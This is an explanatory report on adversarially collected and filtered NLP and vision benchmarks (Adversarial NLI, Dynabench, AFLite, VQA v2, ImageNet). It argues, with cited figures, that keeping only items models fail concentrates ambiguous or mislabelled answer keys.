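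A disputable label can pass human verification. In one example, the context describes *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 horror film and a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The model answered contradiction, but the key is entailment, and both verifiers agreed with the key. The writer explained that it was 2019, so the original was 41 years old and the remake was 15.

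There is a case for each of the three labels:

- **Entailment** is right if the year is 2019 and the name refers to both films.
- **Contradiction** is right if the name refers only to the 2004 film, as it does at the start of the context, because one film can't have two ages. It is also right in 2026 on either reading, since the films are now 48 and 22 years old.
- **Neutral** is reasonable for a solver who accepts that the name covers both films but doesn't know the year, which the context never gives.

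So the item is both ambiguous and unfair, and its answer key went out of date within a year. The verifiers had little reason to notice the date problem because they worked at about the same time as the writer. Williams and colleagues marked the example as requiring outside facts and wordplay, but not as ambiguous. Yet they marked a very similar hypothesis, about the age of a television film of *Henry V*, as ambiguous because the answer depends on the current date. They may therefore have undercounted ambiguous examples.

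### Scores then and now

In the 2019 paper, RoBERTa trained on all the available data scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets. On the second and third, it scored only about two points higher than a version that wasn't given the contexts. Another language model, XLNet, scored lower on the first set but higher on the second (50.7%) and third (48.3%). In 2020, OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored little better than chance.

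Models have improved since then, but few people still report scores on this dataset. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. Even the largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored no higher than 70% on the third round. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) reports best scores between 50 and 67 on the same round for six open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, using a measure that averages performance across the three labels. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters that scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds, well above the 2019 results on the last two. None of these models is close to the strongest of 2026, so their scores don't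 show how hard the dataset is for current AI.

The label problems also matter more as scores rise. In the third round, the linguist disagreed with 2.2% of labels and found another 7.6% ambiguous. If a model got all of those examples wrong, they would account for about a third of its errors at a score of 70%, and nearly all of them at 90%. Similarly, when Madaan and colleagues inspected 40 of the largest Llama model's apparent errors on MultiNLI, they judged all of them at least partly open to interpretation.

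## Dynabench: counting only confirmed model errors

Dynabench turned the method used in Adversarial NLI, where people write examples against a live model and others check the apparent successes, into a general service. It is an open-source website, built by Facebook's AI research group with several universities, where volunteers, linguists and paid crowdworkers try to fool a model. It launched with four tasks (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021). One was a fourth round of natural language inference. In the others, the model had to answer a question by picking out words from a passage, decide whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, or decide whether a statement was hateful. According to *Dynatask* (2022), the platform later added questions about images and the trivia format Quizbowl.

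As in Adversarial NLI, each task runs in rounds, writers see the model's prediction straight away, and their examples help to train the next opponent. Other people then check every example that seems to have fooled the model, and on some tasks they check the rest too. Dynabench also uses the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirm ÷ all examples written

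Kiela and colleagues report confirmed model error rates of 33.2% for inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech. They warn against comparing the tasks, which used different models and interfaces. The inference rate may describe only the new fourth round, because nearly all of the 170,294 examples it supposedly covers must come from Adversarial NLI, where the rate was 9.5%.

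An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool, but they argue that the benchmarks could still be a bargain if they last longer.

### What a mistaken item is worth to its writer

Suppose a writer submits 100 questions. The model's answer differs from the writer's key on 40 of them, and the verifiers confirm the key for 28 of the 40. The model's error rate is 40% before the check, and its validated error rate is 28%.

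If the writer adds ten questions with wrong keys, and the model's answers to all ten are counted as errors, the unchecked rate rises to 50 in 110, or 45%. If the verifiers catch eight of the ten, the validated rate falls from 28% to 27%, or 30 in 110. These mistakes therefore don't help a writer who wants a high validated rate. They would help only if the verifiers missed more than 28% of them, because 28% of the writer's other questions produce a confirmed error.

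This protection weakens as models improve. If the writer honestly fools a model only 5 times in 100, the same ten questions raise the validated rate from 5% to 6.4%, even though the verifiers still catch eight of them.

The same thing happens with pay. Kaushik and colleagues paid writers a $0.15 bonus for every model error. If the model is marked wrong on 95% of questions with wrong keys, a writer earns about 14 cents on average for each one. If the model solves 80% of sound questions, a writer earns 3 cents on average for each of those. Suppose the bonus also requires approval from a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong keys and wrongly rejects 10% of sound questions. Writers then earn about 3 cents for either kind. But if the model solves 99% of sound questions, a writer earns little more than a tenth of a cent for a sound question and still about 3 cents for one with a wrong key.

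### Three opponents of increasing strength

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had already studied how the strength of the opposing model affects the questions people write in *Beat the AI* (2020), and their data became the first round of Dynabench's question-answering task. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, wrote a question about it and highlighted the words that answered it. A program compared those words with the model's answer using F1, which measures word overlap. The model won if the score was above 40%, so that "New York City" would match "New York". Only questions the model lost on went into the dataset, and a worker earned $2.00 for a set of up to five.

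The opponents were BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, which had F1 scores of 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each one. They reviewed samples of every worker's questions and threw out all the work of anyone whose success rate dropped below 80%. They set aside 2,000 questions per opponent for validation and testing, and at least three other people tried to answer each of these. A question counted as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer.

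| Opponent | Attempts that beat the model | Share of those judged unanswerable | Answerable wins per 100 attempts | Unanswerable wins per 100 attempts | Human F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 12.1% | 52 | 7 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 14.6% | 40 | 7 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 17.4% | 36 | 8 | 73.7 |

The wins per 100 attempts come from multiplying the percentages to their left. They are rough, because the answerability check covered only the validation and test questions. Still, answerable wins fell by about 30% from the weakest opponent to the strongest, while unanswerable wins hardly changed. Similarly, in Adversarial NLI, confirmed errors fell faster than unconfirmed ones.

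A question labeled "unanswerable" may still be valid, though, because three people can all fail a hard question. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their check discarded some valid questions. It also let some bad ones through, since a wrong answer key passes if just one of the three people makes the same mistake as the question's writer.

The fall in human F1 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Bartolo and colleagues say that stronger opposing models lead to more complex questions, which makes it harder to tell poor questions from difficult ones. The trend is also less steady by the stricter measure of exact match. People matched the writer's answer exactly on 62.6% of the questions written against BiDAF, 63.9% for BERT and 58.7% for RoBERTa.

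The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the validation and test sets but not from the training sets. If unanswerable questions were as common in the training sets, between about 1,200 and 1,700 of each set's 10,000 questions would have failed the check. The training data were still useful. On the questions written against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model had an F1 of 22.1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, 39.9 after training on the questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on those written against RoBERTa.

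But RoBERTa did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions the stronger the model its training questions were written to beat. Its F1 was 82.8 after training on SQuAD, 80.0 after training on the BiDAF questions, 75.1 on the BERT questions and 72.1 on the RoBERTa questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions had become less like SQuAD's, or that models couldn't learn well from questions designed to beat them. The growing share of doubtful answer keys may also have contributed.

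### Twenty rounds with every label checked

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested the effect of running this kind of collection for much longer. Workers wrote hypotheses about ten paragraphs from old books, and each hypothesis was either entailed by its paragraph or not. One group wrote without a model, a second wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds. Writers facing a model earned a bonus only for examples that fooled it and then passed label verification.

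At least three other workers labelled every hypothesis, including those the model got right, without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and four of the five had to agree. Of 11,000 hypotheses per group, 7,684 passed when there was no model, 7,102 with the fixed model and 6,911 with the retrained one, so the rejection rates were about 30%, 35% and 37%. These counts include hypotheses whether or not they fooled the model, so comparing them isolates the effect of trying to fool one. Trying to do so raised the rejection rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, so most of the rejected hypotheses would probably have been rejected even without a model to fool.

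To compare the three datasets, Wallace and colleagues, with five other researchers, wrote about 1,000 test examples on the same ten paragraphs without using a model. After four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20, a model trained on data from the retrained-opponent group scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary data, which implies that the second model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy with ordinary data levelled off early, so buying more of it would not have closed the gap cheaply.

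The adversarial examples were also more varied, with longer sentences and more complex grammar. A model given only the hypotheses labeled 69.7% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones, so the wording of the adversarial hypotheses contained fewer clues to the label.

The advantage didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two other inference test sets, the models trained on the three datasets scored about the same as one another and as the model before training on any of the new data.

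### Why another experiment favoured ordinary questions

The randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues had a less favourable result. They built three training sets with equal numbers of questions about the same passages:

- questions that had fooled the model
- random questions by the same group of writers, whether or not they had fooled it
- questions by people who wrote without a model.

BERT trained on the ordinary questions did significantly better than BERT trained on the adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. On six of them, the gap in exact matches was more than 10 percentage points. Adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exact matches on 21.9% of the questions that *Beat the AI* had collected against RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

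The random adversarial questions usually made better training data than the ones that had fooled the model. On SQuAD, RoBERTa gave exact matches on 65.4% of questions after training on the random set, 60.0% after training on the questions that fooled the model, and 66.4% after training on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues take this to mean that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. But the result would also make sense if selecting for model failures had concentrated wrong answer keys in the set that fooled the model. Another possible cause is that the questions in that set were less varied. Only 50 questions in one sample of them began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 148 in the ordinary one. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

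Kaushik and colleagues did not check every label or limit the bonus to confirmed errors. Wallace and colleagues got a better result, but differences between the studies other than verification may explain most of it.

The studies differed in the number of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models, and in the longer study by Wallace and colleagues, models trained on ordinary data also did better in the early rounds. The tests differed too. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on the same ten paragraphs that the training examples described, with about 700 training examples per paragraph. When they tested on other datasets, they also found no gain from adversarial data.

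Their adversarial data did no harm on those datasets, perhaps because their model had already learned from several large inference datasets before training on the new examples. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set, the adversarial sets matched the ordinary one on more of the outside tests. Isolating the effect of verification would require collecting data under both bonus rules and keeping everything else the same.

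### How writers found questions that fooled the model

In 2022, a workshop on this kind of data collection held a competition on Dynabench. Each team wrote 100 questions about short passages, and the organisers ranked the teams by validated model error rate. Two teams described how they worked.

The winning team, from the University of Texas at Austin, had a model error rate of 62% before the organisers validated the results. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) explain in *longhorns at DADC 2022* that they began by testing a list of tricks on the model. It often chose words near the part of the passage that most resembled the question, and it almost always answered a "who" question with a name, even if the question made no sense. The team therefore looked for passages with several names or dates that could mislead it. One passage said that the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show,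 moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where it was on June 13, 1935. The question is fair and the answer is clearly the Hillsboro Theatre, but the model chose the Dixie Tabernacle, presumably because the day and month matched.

The team's tests also showed that Dynabench's immediate verdict was weak evidence of a model error. The team once entered a garbled sentence with no sensible answer and marked "September 2004" as the key. When the model picked a different phrase, the site congratulated them on fooling it.

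One of the team's own examples of a successful question has a doubtful answer key. The question asks which nine composers Aaron Copland was excited to be close to while he studied in Paris. The passage says he was excited to be near the French music of Ravel, Roussel and Satie, as well as Les Six, a group of six composers, which makes nine. But the key lists Ravel, Roussel and Satie, the three members of Les Six that the passage names, and Webern, Berg and Bartók, who, the passage says, "also impressed him". The model gave only Ravel, Roussel and Satie, so it was wrong too. The team's members submitted questions only when everyone present agreed on them, so several linguists and computer scientists probably approved this one.

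The other account, *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* by Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), reports that Dynabench marked 47 of their 100 questions as having fooled the model. On review, the writers found that two of the 47 were false successes, because they had highlighted the wrong words and the key didn't answer the question.

Errors in the other direction were more common. In 10 of the remaining 53 cases, the writers thought the model was wrong but Dynabench had marked it right. For example, they asked what a film producer was working on, and the answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model named the original film, and Dynabench accepted this because it shared enough words with the answer key.

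Two in 47 is only about 4%, but the writers judged their own questions before any official verification. If all three read an ambiguous question the same way, they wouldn't have counted it. The model was also fairly easy to beat, getting 55 of the 100 questions wrong by the writers' count, so one would expect few false successes.

Even so, a success took one person about 26 minutes and a pair 46 minutes of combined working time. Romero Diaz and colleagues add that many of their successful questions were unnatural. One began, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Such questions are easy to misread, so they need careful checking even when every answer key is right.

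### Fewer disputed answers than in an ordinary dataset

Sheng and colleagues used a more thorough check for AdVQA, the set of questions about photographs that people wrote to fool a model. Two other people saw each photograph, the question and the model's answer. They judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the photograph was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it can be answered without the photograph. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the photograph contains no people, or several people doing different things. If the two disagreed, a third person decided.

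The writer's own answer never became the key, so a writer who misread the photograph couldn't store a wrong answer. After a question passed verification, ten people answered it independently. Sheng and colleagues occasionally included questions with known answers to identify careless annotators.

Guo later compared AdVQA with VQA v2, an ordinary dataset of the same type that also has ten answers per question. A question counted as disputed if no more than four of the ten people gave the same answer. Guo expected more disputes in AdVQA, because its writers had been trying to fool a model, but only 10.5% of its questions were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. The gap remained among questions that called for neither a yes or no nor a number (19.7% in AdVQA and 33.4% in VQA v2), so a larger share of easy yes-or-no questions doesn't explain it.

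Only after seeing the result did Guo suggest that the validity check had removed ambiguous questions. Requiring verifiers to agree that the model was wrong may also have helped, since that is hard to agree on when a question has several reasonable answers. The two datasets also use different photographs. Measuring the validity check's effect would require ten answers to each question it rejected.

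## Automatic filtering and questions on which people disagree

A program can also apply a failure screen to a finished dataset by deleting the questions that a model gets right. If people disagree more about the remaining questions than about the original ones, the selection must be the cause, because nobody wrote any of them to trick a model. The effect of selection is harder to isolate in sets such as Adversarial NLI, where people write questions to fool a model, because a writer who faces a strong model may turn to borderline cases.

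### How adversarial filtering works

Researchers call this adversarial filtering. An early version helped build *SWAG* (2018), in which a solver chooses the most likely next event in a video from several written endings. A language model generated the wrong endings, and a program repeatedly replaced those that a group of classifiers could easily reject. The classifiers looked only at stylistic features such as word choice and length, and their accuracy fell from 60% to almost chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) used stronger models to write and judge the endings. A generated ending may be hard to reject because it is a sensible continuation, in which case the question has two good answers and the key accepts only one.

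A later procedure, AFLite, deletes whole questions and changes none. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on larger datasets. On SNLI, the inference dataset, it works like this:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random 10% of the examples and set those aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
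2. Pick 50,000 examples at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their labels from the numbers, and have it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each example a predictability score, using only classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left, and stop once fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

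The score is a simple fraction:

predictability = predictions that match the example's label ÷ all predictions for that example

If 50 of 58 classifiers predict an example's given label, its score is 0.86 and the filter will probably remove it. If the given label is wrong and most of the classifiers predict the right one, the score is close to 0 and the filter keeps the example in every round. It also keeps an ambiguous example whose given label half the classifiers predict.

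Repeating the filtering matters because each new set of classifiers learns from data with fewer easy patterns. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

AFLite doesn't always keep wrong labels. In a test on artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues gave most points an extra feature that revealed their class, then flipped the labels of some of these points. AFLite removed most of the points with flipped labels. Presumably the extra feature matched the flipped label, so the classifiers predicted the wrong label too.

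### Eighteen filters and the labels they kept

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to make harder test sets. In their version, the classifiers learn only from training examples, and each round deletes every test example whose label they predict at least 75% of the time. The team filtered SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset once with each of 18 models supplying the numbers in step 1, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

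SNLI and MultiNLI include five people's labels for each test example, and the answer key is the label at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues could therefore measure how often individual annotators agreed with the key on the examples each filter kept. The table gives five of their results for each dataset, from the weakest filter to the strongest.

| Model used as the filter | Agreement on kept MultiNLI examples | Agreement on kept SNLI examples |
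|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa-Small | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

On the examples that the filters deleted in the first round, agreement was about 90%, whichever model they used.

A fall from 88% to 73% is larger than it looks, because agreement on an example can't be lower than 60%, or three votes out of five. With an average of 73.2%, at most a third of the kept examples had a unanimous label, compared with at most 71% in the full MultiNLI test set.

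Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the kept examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Careless annotators make more mistakes on difficult sentences, so some of the disagreement may be about examples that are clear and correctly labelled. Even so, the filtered test compares models mainly on the examples whose keys are least certain.

Comparisons between models also became unstable. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test set. On the examples that remained after filtering with DeBERTa-v3-Large, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. With the 18 models so close together, a few examples could change their order. On the two multiple-choice sets, most scores stayed well above chance and the stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the order varied with the filter.

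Filtering hurt the model that served as the filter most. A separately trained version of the same model usually fell several places in the ranking. None rose, and the only ones that didn't fall that far were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models at once might spread this harm more evenly. They don't expect it to help with disagreement among people, because agreement was low across the filters.

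The evidence is weaker for sets that people wrote against a live model. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. The pattern was broadly similar on the questions from *Beat the AI*. However, writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models in these datasets, and neither was among the strongest. The agreement figures cover only the filtered versions of SNLI and MultiNLI, so they don't show whether sets written against a live model have the same problem.

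### Is a model's failure a good reason to keep a question?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that questions that current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They object, among other things, that such a benchmark can reward a model for being different from the model used to filter the questions, even if it is no better.

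Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a filter keeps only the 200 that the model gets wrong for the benchmark. A second model is also right 80% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It scores about 80% on the benchmark, because about 160 of its 200 errors are on questions the filter removed. A third model corrects 60 of the first model's errors and makes no new ones. It answers 86% of the original questions correctly but scores 30% on the benchmark.

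Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering can delete every question that tests a skill the filter model already has. A later model could lose that skill and the benchmark would not show it.

Bowman and Dahl's third concern is the labels. They distinguish careless mistakes, unclear instructions to annotators and legitimate disagreement, such as over whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Adding annotators can correct careless mistakes, but on a question like this it would only measure how people divide. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that about 20% of examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can outscore people on such examples because it learns which answer the majority usually gives, while each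 person reports only their own view.

The main reply is that unfiltered benchmarks contain shortcuts, such as wording in SNLI's hypotheses that hints at the label, which make models look better than they are. Bowman and Dahl agree that this is a problem but would solve it with better and larger datasets. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, so filtering an existing dataset is an attractive alternative.

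Le Bras and colleagues' results on SNLI show both the benefit and the cost. They trained and tested RoBERTa on the examples that three different filters kept:

| Model used as the filter | RoBERTa | RoBERTa without the context | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older model | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

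Le Bras and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that the filtered set is somewhat harder for people, though the increase in difficulty is much smaller than for models. But they calculated that column from the five original labels, so it also measures how much the annotators agreed with each other.

Filtering with the older model achieved nearly four-fifths of the total reduction in RoBERTa's score without the context and caused a little over half of the total loss in human agreement. Filtering with RoBERTa instead lowered the score without the context by only five more points and human agreement by almost as many. A weak filter therefore seems better for someone who mainly wants to remove shortcuts.

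Le Bras and colleagues also print six of the examples that AFLite kept and describe them as more nuanced than the ones it deleted. At least two have debatable keys. In one, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the key for "A man giving a speech" is neutral. In another, a player kicks the ball towards the goal, and the key for a player passing the ball is contradiction.

The case for filtering is stronger for training. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three parts of HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, was 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all 550,000 SNLI examples, and 94%, 46% and 39% after training on a filtered 182,000. Most of the other tests showed little difference. The labels that this milder filter kept must have been good enough to learn from. With photographs, the filtered data were better than a random selection of the same size but much worse than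 the full dataset. An image classifier scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs after training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

### Disputed answers in VQA v2

Inference examples have only three possible labels, but in VQA v2 people answer questions about photographs in their own words, so their answers can differ in many more ways. Ten people answer each question, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Guo filtered 50,000 of the questions with six vision-language models, then counted how many of the remaining questions had a disputed official answer, meaning one that fewer than half of the ten people gave.

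| Screen | Survivors with a disputed answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One model fails | 44% (median) |
| Three models fail | 59% (median) |
| All six models fail | 66% |

On 13.4% of the questions, all six models failed. Given the shares in the table, the strictest screen therefore kept about 47% of the disputed questions and about 6% of the others, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1.

The disputed share rose partly because the mix of question types changed. People almost never dispute the answer to a yes-or-no question, and few of those questions remain after filtering. But the share also rose within the other types, from 20% to 52% for questions with numeric answers and from 34% to 79% for questions whose answers are neither a number nor yes or no.

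The disputed share was even higher when Guo accepted answers other than the single official one, as VQA's own scoring does. Under this more generous rule, a model failed a question only if fewer than three of the ten people had given its answer. Of the questions that all six models failed, 77% were disputed.

Screening out shortcuts has a similar effect. VQA-CE is a subset of VQA v2 containing the questions for which simple rules learned from the training data give an answer that none of the ten people gave. Guo found that 40% of its questions have a disputed official answer, about twice the share in VQA v2 as a whole.

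A disputed answer can still be right. One photograph comes with the question "What is this man doing?", and the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Two others wrote "looking at something", so the official answer only tied for most common. The rest included "examining" and "cutting specimen", which may all describe the same scene. One of the models answered "Examining specimen" and failed. The key may well be right, but it excludes other answers that are also right.

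Another question asks why the stripe on an animal is the way it is. The ten people gave ten different answers, including "painted", "birth defect", "zebra" and "photoshop", and "photoshop" became the official one. At most a few of these can be true, so the key could easily be wrong. A model that answered "Zebra" failed, even though one person had given that answer and only one had given "photoshop". An undisputed answer can also be wrong, if most of the ten people make the same mistake. The 66% therefore measures disagreement, not the error rate.

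### Training on adversarial data and overconfidence

Disagreement also matters for how confident a model should be. Suppose 60% of people think a statement follows from a text and 40% think the text leaves it open. The key records the majority view. A model that is 95% sure of the majority label looks well calibrated against the key, meaning its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. But its label would match a randomly chosen person's answer only 60% of the time. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) compares a model's confidence with the whole range of labels people gave.

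Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested whether adversarial training data make inference models overconfident. They had reason to expect this, because collecting such data involves two kinds of selection with opposite effects. Looking for examples on which a writer and a model disagree may gather too many ambiguous ones. Discarding those on which the checkers disagree may then leave too few, so that the model is rarely trained on examples that call for low confidence.

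Li and Michael found no clear difference in accuracy between models trained on ordinary and on adversarial data. But the model trained only on adversarial data was considerably more overconfident and worse calibrated, especially on ambiguous examples. Training on both kinds of data reduced the problem. In a note published with their code, they add that the ordinary training data also included a fact-checking dataset, which the paper had not mentioned. The two models' training data therefore differed in subject matter as well as in how people had collected the examples, and either difference could have affected the models' confidence.

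## Measuring the effect on relabelled ImageNet images

The results on SNLI and VQA v2 show how often people disagree with an answer key, not how often the key is wrong. Measuring how a failure screen changes the error rate requires knowing whether the key is right for every item in a pool, including those the screen removes. Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, where this is nearly possible because people have relabelled them twice.

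### Old and new labels

ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its answer key gives each photograph one class. Its makers searched the web for each class name and asked people whether that class appeared in the photographs the search returned. People judged one suggested class at a time, so they could easily accept a wrong one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

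Beyer and colleagues produced a new set of labels called ReaL. Six models suggested classes for each photograph. On about half of the photographs, all the models agreed with the original label, so the researchers kept it. For each of the rest, five crowdworkers judged whether the original label and each suggested class applied. No label passed this review on 3,163 photographs.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and gave it a class. They could look up species and see suggestions from models. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

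Guo relied mainly on this second relabelling, called ReImageNet. An original label counted as wrong if its class was not among the boxed objects, or if the photograph contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" counted as the same, and a label was right if it named any of the objects in a photograph of several. Guo excluded the 2% of photographs that the annotators were unsure about. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% by this rule and 15.7% by the equivalent rule for ReaL.

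### What survives

Guo collected 103 publicly available image classifiers and used 66 of them, all trained with ImageNet labels, for the main measurements. A photograph passed a screen if the models' answers differed from its original label. Guo made the screens stricter by requiring more models to fail, or each model to fail on more random crops of the same photograph.

| Screen | Photographs that survive | Survivors with a wrong label |
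|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 models fail | 14.6% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 models fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 models fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Guo's counts imply that ResNet-50 alone failed on about 59% of the wrongly labelled photographs and 19% of the correctly labelled ones. Requiring all 66 models to fail left about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Adding the other 65 models therefore cut the number of wrongly labelled photographs remaining by a factor of nearly 3, but the number of correctly labelled ones by a factor of nearly 12.

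The 21% also means that about four in five of the wrong labels matched the answer of at least one of the 66 models. Many wrong labels name something that looks similar, and the models had learned from training labels produced by the same procedure. Beyer and colleagues found that models learn the procedure's biases. Photographs in the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time.

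Most of the correctly labelled survivors are also not what a benchmark author would want. In a further 26% of the photographs that survive the strictest screen, the label is right but the photograph shows several labelled objects, so a model may have failed by naming another one. Only 11%, or 204 photographs, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models could name. More attempts would not have separated these from the rest, because when Guo gave the models eight new crops of each survivor, they produced the original label for only 0.7% of the survivors.

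Beyer and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2020. They looked at photographs where a model disagreed with the original label and ReaL supported only one of the two. The original label was usually right when the model was an older one, but the most recent models were right more often than the label.

### A curve for the error rate

The survivor error rate depended mostly on how many photographs survived, and much less on whether Guo had added models or crops. If *p* is the base error rate and *f* is the share of photographs that survive, a single formula fits 462 screens with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

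survivor error rate ≈ 1.3 × *p* × *f*<sup>−0.47</sup>

For the ResNet-50 screen, *p* is 0.111 and *f* is 0.235, so the formula gives 28 or 29%. Each time a stricter screen halves the number of remaining photographs, their error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4, because the screen removes only about 31% of the wrongly labelled ones. The factor is 1.34 when the stricter screen uses more models and 1.49 when it uses more crops of the same photograph.

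The error rate rose more slowly, by a factor of 1.24 per halving, when Guo let each model try 324 crops at different positions and levels of zoom. With that many attempts, a model often gives the original label even when that label is wrong. A set of 324 random guesses among 1,000 classes would include it about 28% of the time. Of the photographs that ResNet-50 first got wrong, it gave the original label on at least one crop for 90% of those correctly labelled and 78% of those wrongly labelled.

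Guo fitted the curve before looking at the results for the other models, then used it to predict the error rates of 213 screens built from 22 models that match images to text, and of 181 screens built from 14 models pretrained on very large image collections. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points for each group. Predictions that assumed either that screens have no effect or that every wrong label survives were off by an average of at least 29 points. This is good evidence that the curve applies to other classifiers, but the tests used the same photographs as the fit.

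Guo also applied the acceptance rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, kept computer-generated images that four models got wrong.
- Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, kept images that a model called CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops.
- Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong in ten crops while choosing among only 200 classes.

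A further test used ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

| Test | Photographs that survive | Predicted error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
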